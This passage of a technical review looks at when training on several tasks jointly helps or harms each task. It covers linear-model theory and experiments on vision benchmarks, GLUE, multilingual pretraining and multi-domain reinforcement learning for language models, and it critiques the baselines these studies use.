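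Neither set of formulas can give a threshold for CIFAR-100 or GLUE. A deep network learns its features during training, so there are no fixed true weights from which to measure a distance. Its heads can also use the same features in different ways, whereas the tasks in these regressions have to share almost everything. Liu and colleagues also study linear networks with several heads and a module narrower than the number of tasks, but for these they obtain only an upper bound on test error. The bound is lower when the narrow module can represent most of what the tasks need and when the signal in the labels is strong relative to the noise.

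### Alignment of the tasks' inputs

Two tasks can have similar true weights and still interfere because their inputs vary in different directions. Wu and colleagues showed this with simulated regressions in which a target task and two auxiliary tasks had nearly parallel weights, with a cosine of about 0.96. They stretched a tenth of the directions in each task's inputs by a large factor, such as 100. The auxiliary task with the same stretched directions as the target produced positive transfer. The one with different stretched directions produced negative transfer when it had few examples and positive transfer when it had many. Its examples mainly helped the model estimate weights that mattered little for the target, so far more of them were needed to benefit the target.

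Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the target's learned weights when the auxiliary task has enough data. The bound depends on

$$c=\kappa(X_2)\,\sin(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\kappa(X_2)$ is the ratio between the most and least stretched directions of the target's inputs, and the sine measures the angle between the two tasks' true weights. The relative error is at most $6c$ plus a term for label noise. This is a very loose guarantee. In the simulation, a ratio of 100 and a cosine of 0.96 make $c$ about 28, so the bound allows an error about 170 times the size of the true weights. It is useful only when the weights are almost parallel and the inputs vary by similar amounts in every direction. It also doesn't compare the joint model with a single-task one. A version for a single ReLU unit requires Gaussian inputs for the auxiliary task.

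Mismatched inputs can also help. Yang and colleagues study tasks with identical true weights, where the mismatch stretches the inputs in some directions and shrinks them in others by the same factor. If the auxiliary dataset is smaller than the target dataset, this kind of mismatch never increases test error and can reduce it. If the auxiliary dataset is larger, matching inputs give the lowest test error.

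Wu and colleagues applied their theory to GLUE by inserting a trainable matrix for each task between that task's word representations and BERT-Large, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. These matrices can rotate and rescale one task's inputs to align them with another's. On CoLA, MRPC, QNLI, RTE and SST-2, the matrices raised the average GLUE score by 2.35% over BERT-Large without them. In separate runs on pairs of tasks, they improved results on 7 of the 10 pairs. All scores are from GLUE's validation set.

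In *When Multi-Task Learning Works*, Wu, Zhang and Ré present the 2.35% gain as confirmation that alignment improves performance. The gain is weak evidence about transfer, because the baseline was BERT-Large without alignment, not a separate network for each task. They also kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only the matrices and heads, which are separate for each task, so the tasks could not influence each other during training. The gain may simply reflect the extra trainable parameters. The LSTM experiments are more informative because the whole network was trainable. Alignment improved accuracy on 13 of 15 task pairs, by up to 4.1 points, but this also compared two kinds of joint training.

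### Label noise and related features

Wu and colleagues' third factor is the optimisation scheme, mainly the weight given to each task. Suppose two tasks have the same inputs and the same true parameters, but only the second has noisy labels. Increasing the weight on the first task reduces the influence of that noise on the shared module. Their method finds the main directions in which inputs and labels are correlated across all the tasks, and gives more weight to tasks that align with those directions.

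On ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, the method raised the average AUC by 0.4 percentage points over the plain sum of losses. With random labels on 20% of one task's data, the average gain over ten pairs of tasks was 1.0 point. The supporting theory covers only linear models whose tasks share their inputs, so its setting is closer to CelebA's than to GLUE's.

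Lee and Ndirango (2019), in *Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers*, study classification with methods from statistical physics. A fixed "teacher" network labels the data for each task, and a "student" network with a shared hidden layer and two heads learns from those labels. Noise in the teachers' weights makes some training labels wrong, but the test labels are clean. The inputs are Gaussian, and the networks are linear except at the output, which converts scores into class probabilities. The relatedness of two tasks is the overlap between the input directions their teachers use, which ranges from 0 if the directions are at right angles to 1 if they coincide.

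The benefit of the auxiliary task is the single-task student's lowest test loss during training minus the joint student's lowest test loss. This avoids the early-stopping problem that Caruana warned about, but the two students can still reach their lowest test losses at different training losses.

In simulations with ten classes, related auxiliary tasks with clean labels helped most. Unrelated tasks with clean labels hurt, while those with noisy labels had little effect. With 100 training examples, the student learned the target task too poorly to benefit from auxiliary tasks, and with very large datasets there was little left to improve. In a separate experiment, keeping the target task at 100 examples and increasing the auxiliary data to 800 examples made related tasks more helpful and unrelated ones more harmful.

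The theory only partly matches these simulations. Lee and Ndirango derive their formulas for an idealised case in which each teacher depends on a single input direction and the student's starting weights already align with the teacher's. The formulas predict that a completely unrelated task has no effect in this case, but unrelated tasks with clean labels were harmful in the simulations. Lee and Ndirango explain the harm with their formula for weakly related tasks. They also trained students with up to five hidden layers and ReLU units, for which they had no exact theory. The pattern was similar but the benefit was generally smaller, which suggests that nonlinear networks need more closely related tasks.

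Label noise has opposite effects in the regression and the classifier. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a noisier auxiliary task always makes the target worse at a given task weight, because the noise enters the shared weights directly. In Lee and Ndirango's simulations, noise made unrelated tasks less harmful, probably because clean labels from an unrelated task pull the shared layer consistently towards features the target doesn't need, while noisy labels pull it less strongly. So in a network with separate heads, cleaner auxiliary labels help only if the tasks are related.

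### Joint training as regularisation

Tasks can also influence each other without sharing any parameters. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, give each of $T$ tasks its own weights $w_t$ and minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(w_t)+\frac{\gamma_1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|w_t\|^2+\frac{\gamma_2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|w_t-\bar w\|^2.$$

The $\gamma_1$ term keeps the weights small, and the $\gamma_2$ term pulls them towards their mean $\bar w$. Setting $\gamma_2$ to zero gives ordinary single-task training. *Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization* (2025) analyses a similar penalty and finds, as in the two-task regression, that a stronger pull always reduces variance but increases bias if the tasks differ.

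Alrashdi and colleagues calculate the test error exactly for Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. As the number of tasks then grows, the joint model has the same test error as separate models with the penalty

$$\frac{\gamma_1+\gamma_2}{2}\|w_t\|^2-\frac{\gamma_2R}{2}(u_t^\top w_t)^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the direction of the task's true weights. The first part shrinks the weights more than before. The second rewards weights that point in the right direction, and $R$ rises from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Nobody could train with this penalty in practice, since $u_t$ is unknown, but it explains where the benefit of related tasks comes from.

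For unrelated tasks, only the extra shrinkage remains. A single-task model could get the same effect from a larger $\gamma_1$, so an unrelated task can seem to help if the single-task baseline has too little regularisation. If the baseline already has enough, the extra shrinkage hurts. In a simulation with four tasks, single-task training did better when the tasks had little in common.

When Alrashdi and colleagues added more tasks that were fairly similar, test error fell until there were about 80 tasks, then levelled off. For networks that do share a representation, *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) derives an upper bound on test error. As in Baxter's result, only the term for learning the shared representation shrinks as tasks are added, here by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ tasks. An upper bound can fall while the actual error rises, so this result doesn't rule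 out negative transfer.

Adding tasks also changes which model sizes work well. In many models, as the number of parameters increases, test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again ("double descent"). For linear regression, Alrashdi and colleagues found the single-task peak at one parameter per training example. With three tasks, the peak moved towards three parameters per example as they increased $\gamma_2$. Joint training could therefore help a model at the old peak and hurt one at the new peak, even if the tasks are equally related in both cases. These peak positions apply only to this linear model, since the number of parameters isn't a comparable measure of what a deep network can fit.

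## When joint training helps or hurts image tasks

The linear models suggest that a second task helps most when it resembles the target task and training data are scarce, and that it does least harm when the encoder has enough capacity for both. Deep vision networks follow these rules only loosely. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) provided some of the early systematic evidence in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* They used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor images from about 600 scanned buildings, with 3.9 million images for training. No building appears in both the training and test sets. Their main tasks were semantic segmentation, depth estimation, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), keypoints (distinctive points in the image) and edges. As in CelebA, every image has labels for every task.

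Standley and colleagues trained a network on each of the 31 combinations of the five tasks, using the plain average of the losses. They repeated the experiment with a smaller network, with about 200,000 training images, and with a different set of five tasks.

With the smaller network, the result depended on the size of the single-task networks. The table shows the average change in loss relative to single-task training, where a positive number is an improvement.

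| Single-task networks used for comparison | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each as large as the joint network | −7.6% | −7.2% | −10.7% | −19.0% |
| Together as large as the joint network | −1.2% | +4.2% | +4.9% | +0.3% |

Here "large" refers to computation per image. The first row compares networks with encoders of equal size, so it measures transfer, which was negative on average. The second row compares networks with equal total computation. For individual task pairs, Standley and colleagues compared each two-task network with half-size single-task networks, which makes joint training look better than a comparison at equal encoder size would.

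### Network size

The smaller network had about 4 million parameters and the larger one 16.5 million. Each set-up had ten pairs of tasks, giving twenty results, one for each task in each pair.

| Parameters | Training images | Results that improved | Median change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.9 million | 11 of 20 | +1.4% | −1.2% |
| 16.5 million | 3.9 million | 12 of 20 | +1.5% | +13.5% |
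| 16.5 million | 200,000 | 8 of 20 | −3.2% | +2.6% |

Standley and colleagues concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit from each other in the larger network. The mean supports this, but the median and the number of improvements barely changed. The mean rose because of five very large gains. Edges improved by 26% to 72% with each of the four possible partners, and keypoints improved by 89% when trained with surface normals. The half-size edge network may simply have trained badly, since edges gained so much from every partner and Standley and colleagues did no hyperparameter search.

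The tasks that helped each other also changed with network size. Training with segmentation made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. Across all twenty results, the correlation between the two network sizes was only 0.08. Some of this instability may be noise. Standley and colleagues left out error bars because their test set was large, but a large test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

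Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) made a stricter comparison in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*. They compared each joint network with single-task networks of the same size, for which they tuned the learning rate, training length and other settings. They tested networks of several depths and widths on CelebA, Taskonomy, a combination of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (two sets of small photographs with ten classes each), and DomainNet. DomainNet has about 410,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, or "domains", such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Each domain has its own images and test score, so it can count as a task even though the classes are the same.

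Royer and colleagues found that joint training generally compared better with single-task training as the networks grew. For photographs and sketches in DomainNet, it went from worse than the single-task baseline to better. But on Taskonomy, several joint networks beat the baseline on depth and none did on segmentation. They chose the task weights that gave the best average test accuracy, which favours joint training, but reused the settings they had tuned for the single-task networks, which favours the baseline.

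In the linear theory, a wide enough shared module removes interference between tasks, but also any benefit from training them together. That could explain why joint training does less harm in larger networks, but not why some of them do better than the baseline. Larger single-task networks may overfit more, which would leave more overfitting for a second dataset to reduce.

### Task weights

Royer and colleagues found that equal weights were rarely best. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the labelled part of STL-10 has 5,000. When a model trains on both, each dataset's weight is the share of examples drawn from it. Sampling in proportion to size would give STL-10 a weight of 0.09, and equal weighting would give it 0.5. The best weight for STL-10 was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the narrowest networks and between 0.1 and 0.3 in larger ones.

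Royer and colleagues trained networks on all six DomainNet domains together and used an automatic search to choose how much weight to give each domain. The search trains twelve networks in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. The weights it found raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 48.0% in the smallest network, but only from 51.5% to 51.8% in the largest. Some domains again lost accuracy even though the average rose. In the smallest network, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on photographs but fell by 1.6 on sketches and 1.0 on infographics. On CelebA, with the forty attributes in eight groups, the best search changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points in the two full-width networks.

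These searches compare one joint network with another, so they don't measure transfer, but they show that a task can lose more than a point, or gain nearly five, when only the weights change. A study that tests only equal weights may therefore report negative transfer that different weights would have avoided, as in the two-task regression.

### Amount of training data

Joint training helped less often with less data in Standley and colleagues' experiments, contrary to a common assumption. When they cut the training set from 3.9 million images to 200,000, the number of improvements fell from 12 to 8 out of 20. Training with depth improved segmentation by 1.7% on the full dataset but made it 12.6% worse on the smaller one. The benefit of surface normals to depth estimation, however, rose from 7.1% to 15.4%.

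This seems to contradict the two-task regression, in which scarce data makes a second task more useful. But the regression assumes that training finds the best solution for the data, and its tasks have simple, fixed relationships. Lee and Ndirango's simulated classifiers are perhaps closer to the vision experiments, and they gained little from auxiliary tasks when the training set was very small. Also, cutting the number of images in Taskonomy reduces the data for both tasks, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a target task with few labels trained alongside an auxiliary task with many.

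Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied joint training in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, using NYUD-v2 and PASCAL-Context, two datasets for tasks such as segmentation and surface normal estimation. Joint training with equal task weights often did worse than single-task training, and increasing the quantity or quality of the data had only a limited effect. A resource-intensive search over fixed task weights helped more.

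### Related and unrelated tasks

In Standley and colleagues' small network, training depth and surface normals together reduced performance on the two tasks by an average of 0.5%, even though both describe the three-dimensional shape of a scene. The best pair was surface normals and edges, which improved by an average of 4.0%.

The results for the second set of tasks were more intuitive. Four of the tasks concerned three-dimensional structure: surface normals, curvature, the edges where one object hides another, and how the scene would look under different lighting. When these tasks were trained in pairs, eleven of the twelve results were gains, most of them under 4%. The fifth task was to reproduce the input image. Adding it made the other tasks 1.8% worse on average, but its own results ranged from a 36% gain to a 24% loss, depending on which task it was paired with.

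Joint training often helped only one of the two tasks. Training with surface normal prediction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases across the four set-ups, but surface normal prediction itself got worse on average in the first three.

Standley and colleagues also tested whether transfer learning could predict which tasks to train together. Zamir and colleagues, who created Taskonomy, had measured how well a network trained on one task could be adapted to another. Depth and surface normals were among the best matches by that measure. In all four set-ups, the correlation between that measure and the benefit of joint training was slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.24. But each correlation is based on only ten pairs of tasks, so a value of −0.12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.70 and 0.55. This rules out a strong positive relationship but not a moderate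 one.

Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) provide a small test of task relatedness in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*. They trained a network of about 42,000 parameters to identify both objects in images that combine two handwritten digits, two items of clothing, or one of each. They also fine-tuned a pretrained network of about 17 million parameters on two CelebA attributes. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, with equal task weights for joint training.

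| Images | Task | Single-task | Joint | Transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | top left | 91.4% | 91.3% | −0.1 |
| | bottom right | 88.9% | 89.5% | +0.6 |
| Two items of clothing | top left | 82.3% | 82.4% | +0.1 |
| | bottom right | 81.1% | 82.0% | +0.9 |
| One digit, one item of clothing | top left | 93.9% | 92.9% | −1.0 |
| | bottom right | 84.1% | 84.6% | +0.5 |
| CelebA faces | goatee | 96.9% | 96.3% | −0.6 |
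| | moustache | 96.4% | 96.3% | −0.1 |

Only the 1.0-point loss is clearly larger than the variation between runs. It occurred in the pair with two different kinds of object, which fits the idea that unrelated tasks interfere, but the other task in that pair did slightly better. The goatee and moustache tasks are closely related, yet neither gained from the other.

Celik and colleagues then compared larger groups of CelebA attributes. For attributes that often appeared together in photographs, the gains over single-task training grew as they added tasks. The gains were smaller for attributes that rarely appeared together, and a few of these did worse. They used their own training method, MOSEL, which varies the task weights at random, so training on the plain sum of losses might not show the same pattern.

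A model's output sometimes shows how a related task does harm. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better*, a 2024 paper on auxiliary tasks, includes Cityscapes images in which training on disparity (inverse depth) caused segmentation errors. The network could split an object into several pieces when its parts were at different distances. These are selected failures, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

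### Pretrained encoders

Many vision systems now start from a large encoder that has already learned general features from other images. Most of the evidence so far suggests that this does not reduce interference between tasks, even though the tasks no longer have to build their shared features from scratch.

In *Single-Input Multi-Output Model Merging*, Garcia Giraldo, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2-base, a pretrained encoder with 86.6 million parameters. They compared joint training on the plain average of the task losses with fine-tuning a separate copy for each task. On average, joint training was 5.4% worse across three tasks on NYUv2 (also called NYUD-v2), 3.7% worse across three on Cityscapes, and 25.7% worse across five on a small subset of Taskonomy. All five Taskonomy tasks did worse. Error rose from 0.0696 to 0.0772 on surface normals, from 0.0126 to 0.0213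 on edges, and from 0.0062 to 0.0105 on keypoints.

The 25.7% figure comes from dividing the single-task error by the joint error for each task. Gama and Grassi's average relative gain instead divides the change in error by the single-task error, which gives a loss of 39.1% for the same results. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

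The Taskonomy result also shows that a large encoder isn't enough to prevent negative transfer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Royer and colleagues, who chose the best task weights for each pair and compared networks of different sizes within the same family. Garcia Giraldo and colleagues used equal weights, more tasks and a single encoder size.

Lack of capacity can't explain the whole 25.7% deficit, because another shared encoder of essentially the same size performed better than the jointly trained one. Garcia Giraldo and colleagues built it by combining the parameter changes from the five separately fine-tuned copies, then training small additional matrices and the heads on a small set of images with labels for all five tasks. This encoder was 17.4% worse than the separate copies, though it had some extra training data.

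Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with several pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SAM and versions of DINO. All were good starting points for training, but the imbalance between tasks remained. The choice of encoder also helped some tasks more than others. SAM was the best for edge detection but much worse than the others for segmentation.

*MTV* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its baseline is a vision encoder trained only to match images with text. Adding any one of several other objectives, such as depth estimation, improved the encoder on every benchmark in the comparison. *MTV* suggests that predicting depth forces the encoder to find the boundaries of objects, which helps it recognise them.

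*MTV* tests whether an extra objective makes a general-purpose encoder more useful, while Garcia Giraldo and colleagues test whether a shared network can match a specialist network on every task. Depth training could improve image recognition even if the shared network estimated depth less accurately than a network trained only for that task.

Some recent papers use baselines that can't measure transfer. *Virtual Task Prompting for Multi-Task Scene Understanding* (2026) reports "MTL gains" on up to 13 tasks, but calculates them relative to TaskPrompter, another multi-task network. A 5% gain would mean that one joint model beat another, and both could still be worse than single-task networks. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) adds both shared and task-specific components to a frozen pretrained encoder. It interprets its lead over other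 multi-task methods on three datasets as evidence that task-specific components resolve conflicts. That is plausible, but the lead could also come from a generally better design.

### Training loss at the tested checkpoint

Most of these studies don't report each task's training loss at the checkpoint they tested, so we can't tell from the final scores whether a model fit the training data poorly or generalised poorly. Garcia Giraldo and colleagues trained their networks until the validation loss stopped improving, which doesn't give the joint and single-task networks the same training loss on edges. The joint network's higher edge error could therefore have either cause.

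Large gains are just as ambiguous. In Standley and colleagues' larger network, training with surface normals improved keypoint detection by 89%, while training with any of the other three tasks left it within about 5% of the baseline. Normals may have supplied features that the other tasks couldn't. Or training may have stalled in the single-task network and the other three joint networks, in which case normals mainly helped the optimiser. The training losses on keypoints would help distinguish these explanations.

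Royer and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also compared performance on the training data. Even where joint training gave better results on the test set, it generally didn't on the training set. In their CIFAR-10 and STL-10 experiment, the single-task networks fitted the training images better, but the joint networks did better on new ones. The joint networks' advantage therefore can't be explained by a closer fit to the training data, and Royer and colleagues describe joint training as a form of regularisation, similar to adding altered copies of the training images. But the single-task networks may have over-fitted by the end of training. An earlier single-task checkpoint, with the same training loss as the joint network, might have matched the joint network's test accuracy.

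## When joint training helps or hurts language tasks

In the first GLUE experiments, joint training mostly helped the small tasks and hurt the large ones. Wang and colleagues built six versions of an LSTM network, using three kinds of word representation with and without attention, and trained each version jointly and separately. The table shows the transfer for each task except WNLI, on which every model has the same score.

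| Task | Training examples | Versions that gained | Average transfer (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 5 of 6 | +4.9 | −0.8 to +8.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 5 of 6 | +5.4 | −1.9 to +9.2 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 5 of 6 | +8.3 | −2.8 to +18.7 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 2 of 6 | −1.3 | −6.2 to +4.0 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 1 of 6 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.2 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 2 of 6 | −0.6 | −4.6 to +3.8 |
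| QQP | 364,000 | 2 of 6 | −0.5 | −3.1 to +2.5 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 1 of 6 | −3.3 | −6.6 to +0.9 |

The single-task networks scored between 50.1% and 53.5% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. They had learned almost nothing from 2,500 examples, so nearly any useful feature from another task would have helped. MNLI is much the same task and has 157 times as many examples, so it is the most likely source of the gain from joint training. That can't be confirmed from a network trained on all the tasks at once.

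The score drops on the large tasks are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues stopped joint training according to the average score over all tasks, so the joint network had one checkpoint for nine tasks while each single-task network had its own. MNLI may have lost points because that checkpoint came too early or too late for it. The joint networks also did worse on a separate set of 1,100 examples that test the MNLI head on features such as negation and quantifiers. The version with attention and ELMo scored 28 when trained on single tasks and 22 when trained jointly, where 100 is perfect. Wang and colleagues suspect interference between MNLI and the other tasks, though the shared checkpoint could explain this drop too.

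### Joint or sequential fine-tuning

Researchers soon replaced these LSTMs with pretrained encoders such as BERT. They could then use a second labelled dataset by fine-tuning the encoder on all the tasks together, as in MT-DNN (2019), or on a supporting task first and then on the target task, as in STILTs (2018).

*When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared joint training with sequential training on all 72 ordered pairs of GLUE tasks, using DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained encoder, and five random seeds. Joint training usually worked better when the target task had fewer examples than the supporting task, and sequential training usually worked better when it had more. This rule held for 49 of the 53 pairs with a statistically significant difference between the methods. Three of the four exceptions had MRPC as the target, for no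 obvious reason.

They also tested the rule directly with QNLI as the target and MNLI as the supporting task, cutting MNLI to sizes ranging from a third to three times that of QNLI. Joint training improved relative to sequential training as MNLI grew, and the two methods performed about equally when the datasets were the same size. They found the same pattern after halving QNLI.

The table shows scores for three of the target tasks and the average over all nine. The two middle columns show averages over the eight possible supporting tasks, and the last column shows results for the best supporting task with the better of the two methods.

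| Target | All nine tasks jointly | Pairs, jointly | Pairs, in sequence | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 67.4 | 66.0 | 61.9 | 76.0 |
| CoLA | 35.8 | 52.7 | 46.4 | 56.5 |
| MNLI | 74.2 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of nine | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 80.7 |

On RTE, choosing the right partner task improved results more than choosing the right method. On MNLI, the partner hardly mattered in sequential training, where pairs averaged 84.0 and the best pair scored 84.3. The long second stage on MNLI probably erased most of the effect of the first stage.

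Weller and colleagues did not report results for training on the target task alone, so we can't tell from these scores whether transfer was positive or negative. A sequential score of 84.0 on MNLI may be no better than ordinary fine-tuning would give. Training on all nine tasks was still clearly a poor choice for MNLI, since it scored 10 points below the sequential average.

### From pairs of tasks to a hundred

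If pairwise results predicted the effect of large mixtures, researchers could choose tasks with less computation. In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using a collection of 107 English tasks. They selected eight task families, such as summarisation, commonsense questions and semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query), with three datasets in each. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model that treats every task as producing text, on each family alone and on each pair of families.

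How often joint training did worse than single-family training depended on whether the models were matched on target data or on total training steps. A two-family model trained for 200,000 steps uses half of them for each family. Joint training did worse in 21 of 56 cases when compared with a single-family model trained for 100,000 steps, which sees the same amount of target data, and in 38 when compared with one trained for 200,000 steps.

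Joint training sometimes helped one task family and hurt the other. Compared with single-family models trained for the full 200,000 steps, training semantic parsing and commonsense questions together raised the parsing score from 72.8 to 76.3 but lowered the commonsense score from 68.4 to 57.8. This pattern held across all seven pairings for each family, with semantic parsing always improving and commonsense always getting worse.

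Aribandi and colleagues then picked the four task families that had helped the others most, 48 tasks in total. They mixed these tasks into T5's pretraining and fine-tuned the resulting model on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

| Labelled tasks added to pretraining | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 48 chosen from the pairwise results | 76.4 |
| 55 chosen at random | 77.0 |
| All 107 | 79.9 |

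The chosen tasks did no better than random ones, which is fairly good evidence that average pairwise benefit is a poor guide to choosing pretraining mixtures. This result doesn't show that adding tasks is always best, because the full collection includes the SuperGLUE tasks themselves, while the selection left out the reading-comprehension family, including BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task. The pairwise runs tested how well a model did on tasks it was learning jointly, whereas the SuperGLUE runs tested how good a starting point it was for more training.

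### Transfer measured in data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers usually judge the model by its loss on held-out text, but a drop from 2.52 to 2.50 is hard to interpret. Researchers who study how loss changes with model size and data therefore often convert the drop into an amount of data.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in models trained first on general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. They calculated how much data like that in the smaller dataset a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. The amount needed beyond the fine-tuning dataset itself is the "effective data transferred". They found that pretraining in effect multiplies the size of the fine-tuning dataset. This benefit has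 a limit, which *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates by extending a fitted curve to unlimited pretraining data.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, applied a similar measure to joint training, with each language as a task. They trained one model on the target language alone for $d$ = 42 billion tokens and recorded its held-out loss. They then trained a bilingual model on equal parts of the target language and a source language, and counted the total number of tokens, $b$, that it needed to reach the same loss in the target language. The transfer score is

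$$\text{score} = \frac{2d-b}{d}.$$

Suppose a Portuguese model reaches a loss of 2.50 after 42 billion tokens, and a model trained on equal amounts of Portuguese and Spanish reaches it after 63 billion. If Spanish had no effect, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens, so the score is $(84-63)/42 = 0.5$. Its 31.5 billion tokens of Spanish replaced 10.5 billion tokens of Portuguese. If it had needed 105 billion tokens in total, including 52.5 billion of Portuguese, the score would be −0.5. A score of 1 means that Spanish was as useful as more Portuguese, and a score of 0 means that it neither helped nor hurt.

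A positive score means that the source language reduces the amount of target-language data needed, which is valuable when that data is scarce. But joint training doesn't necessarily save computation on the target language. In this example, the bilingual model processed 50% more tokens than the Portuguese one.

This measure compares how much data each model needs to reach the same performance on new text, while a comparison at matched training loss shows which model performs better on new text. The bilingual model would score 0.5 whether it reached 2.50 early because it learns to fit Portuguese faster or because it generalises better at a given training loss.

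The two measures differ little when a model trains on each text only once, because its training loss then stays close to its held-out loss. The difference matters more for languages such as Swahili, which have so little text that the model has to train on it many times.

On average, languages interfered with each other, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, did better. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return (correlation −0.11), although related languages tended to help each other about equally. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores are less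 certain than these general patterns.

They also measured what happens as a model learns more languages. For $K$ equally sampled languages, $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens per language, they fitted the loss as

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The first fraction is the part of the loss due to limited model size, and the second is due to limited data. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the first by about 16% and lowers the second by about 5%. Adding languages therefore leaves less model capacity for each, as in the linear models, but each also needs slightly less data of its own. By this formula, a developer could use a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total to quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss on any of them. This would take 32% fewer tokens per language but about 3.8 times as much computation.

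### Reinforcement learning on several domains

Much recent work on joint training uses reinforcement learning, with domains such as mathematics, coding and science as the tasks. The model writes several answers to a problem rather than copying a given one, and a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code. Training then makes the successful answers more likely.

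In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and questions about tables. They trained language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on each domain alone and on all 18,000 problems together. On every domain, the joint models did about as well as the models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

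This comparison favors joint training more than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average over 13 tests from all the domains, even for the single-domain models, so the checkpoint they kept for the logic-only model may not have been its best on logic. Each test also had at most 200 problems. With 200 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to hide a moderate amount of transfer in either direction.

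*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 14 million examples and trains it with reinforcement learning on five domains, separately and together. The table compares the jointly trained model with the specialist trained on each domain alone.

| Domain | Test | Specialist | Joint | Transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
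| | AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 73.4 | +3.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v5 | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| | LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.9 | 56.6 | −2.3 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 7.2 | +0.9 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 90.9 | 93.5 | +2.6 |
| | IFBench | 59.5 | 61.2 | +1.7 |
| Using tools | BFCL v3 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

Extra practice on the target domain can't explain the gains. Each specialist trained on 51,200 problems (400 steps of 128). The joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all five domains, so if problems were mixed randomly in proportion to dataset size, it would have worked on about 32,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 tool-use problems.

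The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the paper reports accuracy on each over 64 attempts. The joint model beat the specialist by 21 to 50 points on four of them, and without these four it would have been slightly behind overall. If we treat the 30 problems as a sample of possible problems, the standard error of the 3-point gain is also about 3 points. The science baseline is also weak, since the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, higher than both the science specialist and the joint model.

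The joint model was also worse at a skill these tests don't measure, which is judging whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that the joint model averaged 58.1 on this task, while the specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1. The paper tried only one prompt wording, which may explain part of the gap, but a difference of at least 18.9 points deserves a follow-up.

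In other experiments, joint training slightly reduced performance on mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Compared with single-domain training, joint training lowered accuracy on mathematics from 82.8% to 80.4% but raised it on science from 38.3% to 40.0% and on logic from 88.1% to 95.4%. The gain on logic is doubtful, because the logic-only model reached 97.7% in the paper's training logs. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding physics problems to mathematics training improved results on broader tests by 0.8% on average but slightly reduced performance on mathematics.

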